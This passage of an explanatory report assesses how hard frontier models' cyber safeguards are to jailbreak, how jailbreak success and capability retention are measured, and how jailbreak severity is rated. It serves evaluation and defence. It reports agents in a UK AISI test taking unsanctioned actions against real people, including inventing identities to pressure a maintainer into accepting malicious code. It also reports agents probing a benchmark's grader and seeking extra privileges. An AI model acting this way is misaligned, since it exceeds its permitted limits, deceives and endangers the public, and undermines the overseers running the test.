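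Anthropic repeated on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, but it didn't take this to mean that none existed. It had said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and it aimed to make finding one very expensive.

Anthropic's announcements leave out much of the information needed to compare this result with UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6. They give the total hours, but not how many each tester spent or what inside information the testers had. An hour from company staff who know the system would count the same toward the total as an hour from a newcomer. The announcements also don't say how long UK AISI spent on Fable 5, which would be the most useful figure because the same institute broke GPT-5.5 in six hours.

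There are reasons to think Fable 5 really was harder to break. UK AISI was among the testers, so Anthropic's use of weaker testers can't fully explain the difference. Anthropic had moved staff between teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, which fits Davies's finding that engineering effort drives resistance. The model's large safety margin also left attackers less room.

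The US government's CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them in response to the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment is secondhand, however, and includes no search times or success rates.

People claimed success almost immediately after the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported on a hacker who said he had broken the safeguards with prompts alone, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Amazon's technique did get past the safeguards, but Anthropic considered it narrow because it unlocked only routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. Neither case contradicts Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

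When a classifier blocks a cyber request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that may answer instead. Anyone checking a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore has to confirm that Fable 5 wrote the answer. Anthropic notifies users when a request is passed on, but a screenshot on social media may not include the notice.

### One set of attacks on four models

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is the closest thing to a direct comparison between companies. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that automatically combined the parts into new attacks. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions, covering cybersecurity along with chemical, biological and other threats. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

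The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either in this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each. For Grok, an attack that worked across all the domains cost $58, and one in cybersecurity cost $24.

These prices leave out the cost of building the toolkit, and FAR.AI deliberately held back some of its attacks. It also based the headline figures on a low-effort attacker. For some models, a person with jailbreaking expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The leaderboard is therefore best for identifying models with weak safeguards. It is less useful for comparing two models with strong safeguards, because both get the same result, "more than $14,000".

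### GPT-6 Astra and the newest models

For Astra, OpenAI again gave four private firms grey-box access, including feedback on what each stage of the safeguards had blocked. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This result may overstate the improvement on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had changed its description of a qualifying result. With GPT-5.6, an attack passed the first filter if it produced prohibited output on several examples. With Astra, the testers looked for attacks that unlocked prohibited behaviour and left the model able to do the relevant work, and OpenAI assessed both. A jailbreak that would have counted as a finding for GPT-5.6 in June might therefore not have met the criteria for Astra in August.

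OpenAI's own staff first tested Astra with attacks that had worked on earlier models. Neither these attacks nor systematic variations of them produced a successful exploit on the benchmark OpenAI used. The staff then searched for new techniques, focusing on attacks that might work across many tasks, and found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing. It doesn't say whether any of these jailbreaks were universal.

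OpenAI also measures how often its models refuse a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The test measures only the model's own refusals, without classifiers or other production safeguards. It also favours the newer model, because OpenAI built the set from prompts that attacking models had designed to break older models. To see whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to train Astra.

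Even a high refusal rate doesn't measure how long it would take to find a universal jailbreak. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance that at least one worked. But a prompt that worked once might fail on the next request. A universal jailbreak has to keep working from one request to the next, and testing separate prompts doesn't measure that.

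The part of Astra's system card on jailbreak testing describes no testing by UK AISI or CAISI. This makes Astra's results harder to compare with those for GPT-5.6, where UK AISI had the most success. UK AISI's blog has a post about Astra, but it concerns attacks the model carried out in simulations without authorisation, rather than users bypassing its safeguards.

The blog also has no posts on the misuse safeguards of Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon. UK AISI may still have tested them, since it doesn't always publish such results itself. For example, its findings on GPT-5.6's safeguards appeared in OpenAI's system card.

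### The results side by side

| Model | Tester | Access | Effort | Outcome | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Cyber queries supplied by OpenAI; other access not stated | Six hours of expert work | Universal jailbreak that worked on every query | OpenAI, Digital Watch |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Grey-box, with exact policy wording | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI |
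| GPT-5.6 | Four private firms | Grey-box | More than a month from 3 June | Findings, all addressed before launch | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, automated | Internal | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Universal jailbreaks | OpenAI |
| Fable 5 | US government, UK AISI, private firms, Anthropic | Not stated | Thousands of hours in total before launch | No universal jailbreak reported by 30 June | Anthropic |
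| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | Not stated | Automated toolkit, same attacks on each model | None found; estimated cost over $14,000 | FAR.AI |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Not stated | Same toolkit and attacks | Universal jailbreaks for under $300 | FAR.AI |
| Astra | Four private firms | Grey-box | Not stated | None that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI |
| Astra | OpenAI | Chain of thought and internal policies | About 200,000 GPU hours in one part of the search | New jailbreaks; not stated whether universal | OpenAI |

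Developers are the main source for most of these results. The results can still be true, and OpenAI published unflattering findings about its own product. But the developer decides how much detail to release, which is why the effort and access columns have so many gaps. FAR.AI is the only tester in the table that designed its own comparison across companies and published the results itself.

### Why hours are a poor measure

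The search times (ten minutes, seven hours, six hours and "within hours") come from different models, and probably from different subjects and levels of access. Davies's figures show that a change of subject alone can alter the time by a factor of 30. The search times are therefore not enough to conclude that safeguards improved quickly in 2025 and then stopped improving.

How long a search takes also depends on chance. Suppose a tester has the same probability of finding a jailbreak in each hour of work, however long the search has already lasted. If one search succeeds after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time runs from about 1.6 to 237 hours. Even a fair comparison between two models would be unreliable if testers broke each of them only once.

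Testers' experience makes the comparison even harder. Those who broke the last model start with ideas that may work on the next one, so a short search could reflect their preparation rather than weaker safeguards. If testers need three hours both before and after OpenAI repairs a flaw, the repair may still have helped, because their greater knowledge of the system could have offset it.

The first success also doesn't show how many other jailbreaks exist. A model with one well-hidden flaw could take six hours to break, the same as a model with hundreds, if the testers got lucky. Developers learn more by repeating the search after repairs, especially if they record how long each new jailbreak takes to find and use fresh testers as well as experienced ones.

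### What "none found" means

A search that finds nothing can still set a rough limit on how easy a jailbreak is to find. Suppose Anthropic's "thousands of hours" meant 3,000. If every hour had the same chance of success, and a universal jailbreak took 1,000 hours to find on average, the testers would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. That would suggest the average was probably longer than 1,000 hours for people like them, with the access they had.

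The limit is much weaker if most of those hours had little chance of success. If only 150 of the 3,000 hours came from people as skilled as UK AISI's best red-teamers, the same calculation would put the lower limit on such experts' average time at only 50 hours. That is still far longer than six hours, but a determined group could easily spend that much time. Outsiders can't tell which figure is more accurate without knowing who spent the hours.

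The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the outcome of a search depends on who runs it. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak in the model, while UK AISI found them in every round of testing before launch. These results can both be correct, because FAR.AI automatically combined known techniques, whereas UK AISI's experts had inside information and could invent new ones. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported. The leaderboard alone would have made Sol and Fable 5 look equally secure.

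A result of "none found" also becomes less reassuring after release, because far more people start looking. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average. A popular model could attract 100 people who each spend ten hours looking in a single weekend. If they work independently and have the same chance of success per hour, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

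## Measuring whether a jailbroken model can still do the work

A tester who finds a promising jailbreak still has to check whether the model can do skilled work under it, because a prompt can get past every safeguard but distract the model so much that it can't finish difficult tasks. OpenAI tested candidate jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in two stages. The first used graded answers to a set of prohibited requests. Jailbreaks that passed went on to CyberGym and ExploitBench, which require an agent to complete long technical tasks.

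Cost is one reason to start with the short test. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one full run of its test costs about $3,000. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports an average cost of $204 per attempt by Claude Mythos Preview, so three attempts at each of the 41 tasks come to about $25,000. Few testers could afford that for every candidate jailbreak in a search that produces hundreds, whereas the short test's few dozen graded answers cost very little.

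### What graded answers miss

The result of the first stage depends heavily on the grader. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and graded the same kinds of response in different ways. One class of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when graded by keyword matching, which usually only checks for refusal phrases. The rate was 2.7% when graded by a language model with stricter scoring instructions. Most of the responses apparently contained neither a refusal nor real help.

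*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automated graders on responses that people had already labelled, and warns that each grader defines success differently. An attack can therefore look stronger in one study than in another because the studies used different graders.

The success rate also depends on the number of tries. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the stricter grader. An attacker who wants one answer can sample until a good one appears, but an agent in the middle of a long task would need a good response at every restricted step.

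Even perfect grading of short answers would not show whether a jailbroken model can still do the work, because grading them doesn't require running them. Small losses in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a jailbreak reduced a model's success rate at each step from 99% to 98%, the change would barely show in its scores on short answers. Over 100 steps without retries, the share of finished tasks would fall from 37% to 13%.

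Models struggle with long tasks even when nobody has jailbroken them. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its deployment safeguards, and it solved all 22 medium and hard single-objective challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 91% in vulnerability research and exploitation. On longer, multi-step scenarios, it solved 7 of 11 at least once but averaged 28%. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents generally: past a certain task length, success rates fall sharply and small errors turn into failures the agent can't undo. That length varies with the model and the kind of work, so testers can't predict how a model will do on long tasks from its results on short ones.

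The first stage can also reject a jailbreak it should have kept. Many steps in vulnerability research look like ordinary debugging, so a jailbreak that never elicits an openly prohibited answer might still let an agent complete them. Nobody would notice the mistake without running the second stage. Running its long tests on a random sample of rejected candidates would show how often this happens.

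### CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw

CyberGym, built at the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found these vulnerabilities by feeding random inputs to open-source programs until something broke, and the projects' developers have since fixed them.

In the main version of a task, the agent receives the program's source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, typically about two dozen words. It must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test the input on a running copy of the program, read the result and revise. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, so much of the work is finding how an input could reach the faulty part. According to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, human experts need about five hours to reproduce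 a known vulnerability from a public report.

The benchmark runs the agent's input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. Both contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the old version but not the fixed one. This removes the first stage's grading problem, because no person or model has to judge whether an answer looks convincing.

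The best model in the 2025 paper solved 22% of a random subset of 300 tasks. Sol scored 83.6% in OpenAI's experiment, although OpenAI may have given it more steps or better tools. The higher score makes it much easier to detect whether a jailbreak reduces the model's capability.

The score leaves out most of an attack. The description tells the agent roughly where the flaw is, and when Wang and colleagues withheld it, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the vulnerabilities. Each task ends at the crash, before the agent would have to build an exploit. All the flaws are memory-handling errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so the test doesn't cover web applications, faulty logic or weak cryptography. A newer version, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects and covers more of the process by having the agent find and patch each flaw as well as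 reproduce it.

An input that crashes the fixed version of a program earns no credit, because the intended flaw alone can't have caused the crash. But the input may have triggered a different, unknown flaw. Wang and colleagues collected 759 such inputs, found that 35 of them still crashed the latest versions of the programs, and traced those to nine zero-days. A jailbroken agent could therefore fail a task but still find a zero-day, which would be more valuable to an attacker than the intended answer.

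### ExploitBench: climbing toward control

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench gives partial credit on each of its 41 browser-engine vulnerabilities by dividing the work into 16 capabilities, arranged in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are running the flawed code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside the engine, extending that control beyond the engine's protective sandbox, and running code of the attacker's choice.

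The agent can submit its work as often as it likes within 300 turns. To earn credit for the higher tiers, it must pass random challenges that require the degree of control it claims to have, in all three rounds, each with different values. An agent therefore can't score by merely claiming success or copying an answer from a published write-up. In the main set of runs, 429 submissions relied on fixed memory addresses, which change between rounds, and none earned credit that way.

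Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities to run arbitrary code, typically succeeding between turns 110 and 200. A jailbreak for this kind of work would therefore have to remain effective for well over a hundred turns, which is much harder than eliciting a dozen separate answers.

Lee and Brumley deliberately stop measuring once the exploit works in the test. They don't measure whether an agent can turn it into a usable attack that avoids security software, or whether the exploit would still work on a machine with slightly different software.

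Partial credit shows where a jailbroken agent gets stuck, but averaging the scores can hide this. OpenAI counts the capabilities a model shows in any of five attempts at a vulnerability, divides by 16, and averages the results over all 41 vulnerabilities. An agent that got no further than running the flawed code on every task would earn two of the 16 capabilities each time and score 12.5%, having done little more than read the patch supplied with the task. Another agent that earned all 16 capabilities on five vulnerabilities and none on the rest would score 12.2%. The second result is worse for the browser's users, so testers need the highest tier reached on each task as well as the average.

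### OpenAI's experiment on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used CyberGym to evaluate the best universal jailbreak from its automated search. It ran the attack with blocking off to measure how the jailbreak affected the model's ability, and with the safeguards working to measure how much an attacker could accomplish.

| Condition | Tasks solved | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% | Normal performance |
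| Sol with the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% | Performance the jailbreak leaves intact |
| Sol with the jailbreak, safeguards on, before repairs | 10.0% | What the attack achieved at first |
| Sol with the jailbreak, safeguards on, after repairs | 0% | What the same attack achieved later |

Capability retention is the share of a model's normal performance that remains under the jailbreak with the safeguards off. Here the jailbroken model scored 83.0, compared with 83.6 normally, so it retained about 99%. The attack success rate is the share of tasks completed through the jailbreak with the safeguards on, which was 10.0% before the repairs. That is about 12% of the 83.0 achieved without safeguards, so the safeguards blocked about 88% of what the jailbroken model could otherwise do.

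Testers need both measurements because very different jailbreaks can have the same attack success rate. A hypothetical second attack that leaves the model with only 20% of its normal ability, but gets 60% of the remaining work past the safeguards, would also solve about 10% of the tasks. If the attacker then learned to avoid every block, this second attack would rise to only about 17%, because the weakened model can't do any better. OpenAI's jailbreak would rise to 83%, because its retention is high and only the safeguards keep the attacker from using the model's full ability.

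The 12% figure also shows that the first stage can be misleading. If a typical task took 100 turns, each with the same independent chance of getting past the safeguards, a pass rate of about 98% per turn would produce that figure. Such a jailbreak would look almost perfect when tested on separate requests. The attack may instead have worked on only one kind of task, and the overall score can't distinguish these cases.

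A 10% success rate should not be very reassuring either, since it would mean reproducing about 150 of the full set of 1,507 vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's description of the experiment gives percentages without the number of tasks behind them, so the 99% retention figure is less exact than it looks. If each score came from 300 tasks, chance alone could shift the difference between 83.6% and 83.0% by about six percentage points either way, and the true retention could be as low as 92%. With all 1,507 tasks, the margin would shrink to under three points, and retention would be at least about 96%. These margins treat the two runs as separate samples, and comparing the results task by task would probably narrow them. Even with the wider margin, the data rule out a large loss of ability, which is what matters most for deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

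### How much the final zero proves

A model that scores zero may still have some chance of success. If each of *n* independent trials has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If all of 300 trials fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If all of 1,507 trials fail, the limit is about 0.2%.

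This calculation covers one attack, on tasks like those in the test, against the safeguards as they stood that day. OpenAI reports the drop to 0% "for this attack". Adding tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not widen what it covers. If the repaired safeguards detect a feature common to all of the attack's prompts, the attack would fail on another 1,000 tasks for the same reason, and those failures would not show what happens when the attacker changes that feature.

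Testing variants of the attack would broaden the experiment. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out that most jailbreaks have adjustable settings, but research papers tend to report only one or a few combinations. They propose that testers also report how much success varies between variants, and how much a whole family of variants covers that a single one misses. OpenAI could do this by repeating the CyberGym run with altered versions of the repaired attack. A zero across 50 variants would be much better evidence than a zero for the original, but it would still be weak evidence about a different kind of attack, and UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its work on the same model.

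### Does jailbreaking make a model worse?

Developers once had some reason to hope that jailbreaks would partly defeat themselves. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss of ability its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so that refusals after a weak attack aren't mistaken for a loss of ability. OpenAI's scores for Sol imply a jailbreak tax (the accuracy lost to the jailbreak) of about 0.7%.

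The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, is difficult to measure on harmful questions because few people can judge whether a weapon design would work, and a model that refuses to answer provides no baseline score. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by training or prompting models to refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers, then applying eight jailbreaks and grading the responses. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92%. Attacks that were equally good at getting answers often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most successful attacks drew answers to more than 99% of the questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

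Newer models have weakened the hope that jailbreaking makes a model much less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, chosen mainly to measure biological knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model that was allowed to think at length, lost 7.7%. This is partly because many of the attacks disguised the request in a cipher, which the stronger models were better at decoding.

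Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for capable models, but they compared three sizes of a single 2024 model family, none of which could reason at length the way Opus 4.6 does. The attacks also differed, since most of Anthropic's came from experienced red-teamers who had been working against deployed safeguards. These differences make the newer result the better guide to current models.

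Long tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40% on an agentic task. They also found larger losses on questions that need more reasoning, and suggest that small errors may build up over many steps, though they didn't test this directly.

Zhu and colleagues' 40% loss is an average over several jailbreaks, good and bad, whereas OpenAI's loss of less than 1% is for the best jailbreak it had. An attacker who can choose will use the best one too. In the biology tests, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest automated attack, which got between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on the three models that had them. Making the attack better at evading the classifier didn't make the model's answers worse.

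UK AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also didn't appear to make the model worse at public hacking tests. OpenAI gives no scores for these jailbreaks, so they can't confirm a figure like 99%. But OpenAI found its jailbreak through automated search, while UK AISI's experts developed their own, so the similar findings make it less likely that OpenAI's result was peculiar to one attack.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release shouldn't count on jailbreaks to meaningfully reduce its ability. That seems right for cybersecurity as well. Some jailbreaks do cripple the model, and testers can reasonably give those less attention, but developers can't assume that the next jailbreak will have the same effect.

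It is uncertain whether retention stays this high in work that lasts for days. CyberGym tasks are long compared with a chat but short compared with a search for unknown flaws in a hardened browser. A jailbreak's damage to capability might only become visible in that longer work, where it would be hard to measure because scores are low even without a jailbreak. Sol averaged 28% on Irregular's long scenarios, of which there are only 11, so even the loss of a third of that ability could be difficult to distinguish from chance variation.

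### Containing the test

To measure how much skill a jailbroken model retains, evaluators give a capable agent an attack task and turn off the systems that would normally interrupt it. The agent may then attack something outside the test.

This happened at UK AISI in July 2026, during tests of models' capabilities. No jailbreak was involved, but the conditions resembled a retention test because the developers' cyber classifiers were off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff did 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, with access to the open internet. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

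In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. Another member of the public opened an agent's suspicious code in an isolated environment, which contained it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

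The figures imply that about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with one of 35 for Sol. Neither rate reliably predicts how often this would happen elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. They hadn't broken out of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran. Out-Law, a news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some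 runs where they had everything they needed.

Staff discovered the problem when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July. UK AISI had no dedicated system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and is now adding one that can flag or block actions outside the test. It will also require a specific justification for internet access, restrict what agents can reach, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

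Tests of known vulnerabilities are easier to contain than simulated network attacks. ExploitBench supplies the source code, the programs and the usual tools in one package, so an agent needs the internet much less. The agent still needs firm limits inside the package. When Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs, they found 19 cases of agents probing the grading system or trying to gain extra privileges, and two of agents trying to write files outside their permitted folder. The restrictions stopped all of these attempts.

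Even with the network closed, an agent can produce details of unpatched flaws. CyberGym's agents found zero-days by accident while working on old flaws, and the models testers now jailbreak are far better at finding them. Wang and colleagues reported the new flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the inputs that triggered them until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. A team measuring jailbreaks needs the same arrangement before it starts, since its records may contain both a working jailbreak and the unpatched flaws the model found with it.

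## Rating how serious a reported jailbreak is

Someone has to judge whether a reported jailbreak calls for a fix in the next update, an emergency change or withdrawal of the model, because test scores alone aren't enough to decide. In June 2026, Anthropic, Amazon and the US government had no common scale for this judgement, and a dispute over one report took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

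### The Fable 5 suspension

On the night of 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report on the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it wasn't an obvious company to report a concern.

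An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written order, which came at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

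The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump signed off on the order soon afterwards.

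The order gave no details of the national security concern, so the public reasons come mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. Some said the report showed that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the underlying Mythos model that posed a threat. An administration official said other companies' models didn't count as national security threats because they didn't surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first so the government could make sure its own security systems were ready. Another source blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the government wouldn't have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

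Most of these reasons concern the model's power and the company's conduct. They have little to do with how much this jailbreak unlocked, which was the point Anthropic wanted to argue about.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The new caution affected OpenAI too. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had been asked to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

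### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, to review the Amazon report. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the firm she runs, she explained that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with deliberately planted ones. Fable 5 refused their first request but gave useful answers to other requests, of a kind defenders make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing patches. According to Anthropic, the model in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

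Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she thought nobody could remove that ability without making the model worse at all three. She had also been part of the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders from earlier export controls. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on which exports to control, had added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the measure on Fable 5.

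Her argument about the harm to defenders is stronger than her claim that there was no bypass. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop this work, but whether they did depended on how the researchers asked. Anthropic treated the report as a bypass and trained a new classifier to block the technique. It also lists exploit development among the activities Fable 5 should refuse. The safeguards therefore failed, though the failure may not have mattered much.

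Anthropic argued that it didn't, because weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. An attacker who could get identical code from Haiku 4.5 would have no reason to jailbreak Fable 5 for it. Anthropic called this a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets past the classifiers but only for requests they block as a safety margin.

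The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the flaws in the report, but it is less informative about the technique. Planted flaws may be easy to spot, and a model may remember known ones from its training data. If the same requests also worked on a program with a flaw that only Fable 5 could find, the weaker models would not match its result. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models. Testing this claim would require trying the technique on harder, unfamiliar code and running the other models on the same code.

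CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards, as Anthropic reports it, concerns the whole set rather than the reported jailbreak. It doesn't show how serious the jailbreak is, because safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious weakness.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would stop across the industry. A scale for rating jailbreaks would let both sides argue about a specific score.

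### Anthropic's four axes

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The ratings run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
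- Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

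The capability gain axis concerns knowledge of hacking, while the ease of weaponization axis concerns knowledge of how to prompt AI models. A jailbreak might produce expert exploits but need a very skilled prompter, or it might let anyone extract advice that only a beginner would find useful. Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain. If a model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to sort them.

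The assessor scores capability gain first, and if that score is zero, the jailbreak rates CJS-0. If the scores were simply added, a technique that is public, easy and broad could score high on the other three axes and be rated as serious while giving attackers nothing new. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0, while a publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

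If capability gain is above zero, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. If a point on any axis tripled the risk, for example, two more points would multiply it by nine. Anthropic calls the levels "logarithmic in spirit", but it doesn't connect the points to any measured quantity. The total therefore ranks jailbreaks by judgement and can't be converted into expected damage.

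Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced one output so dangerous that it requires a response by itself, the developer has no way to fix the problem soon, or the jailbreak could become much worse when combined with other open findings.

On Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain, and the rating would end there. An official who believed the technique gave access to something no other model offered would score it much higher. The requests were ordinary, which suggests a high score for discoverability, and similar requests might work on many programs, which would raise the score for breadth. The two sides could have agreed on discoverability and breadth and still reached opposite ends of the scale because they disagreed about capability gain.

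### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the same output can get different ratings, depending on whether a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021 or today. Suppose the model found it in 2021 and the jailbreak worked for no other vulnerability. An assessor would probably score capability gain at or near the maximum, because even experts lacked what the model supplied. Breadth would be zero. If the technique also needed a skilled prompter and the person who found it kept it secret, the other two scores would be low, and so would the total. But Anthropic gives new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely deployed software as a reason for raising the level, so an assessor who used only the total would badly underrate this jailbreak.

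In the present-day case, capability gain is zero, which alone makes the rating CJS-0. An organisation that never installed the fix for Log4Shell is still open to attack, but an attacker can find it with a free scanner and doesn't need a jailbreak. The rating measures only the danger the jailbreak adds, so it can be zero even when the flaw is severe. The rating also needs a date, because a CJS score from 2021 would be wrong today.

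The change would also be gradual. When a flaw first becomes public, some attackers know how to use it before most scanners can detect it. During that period, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a jailbroken model that explains the flaw still gives attackers anything new.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, names OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members and says the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

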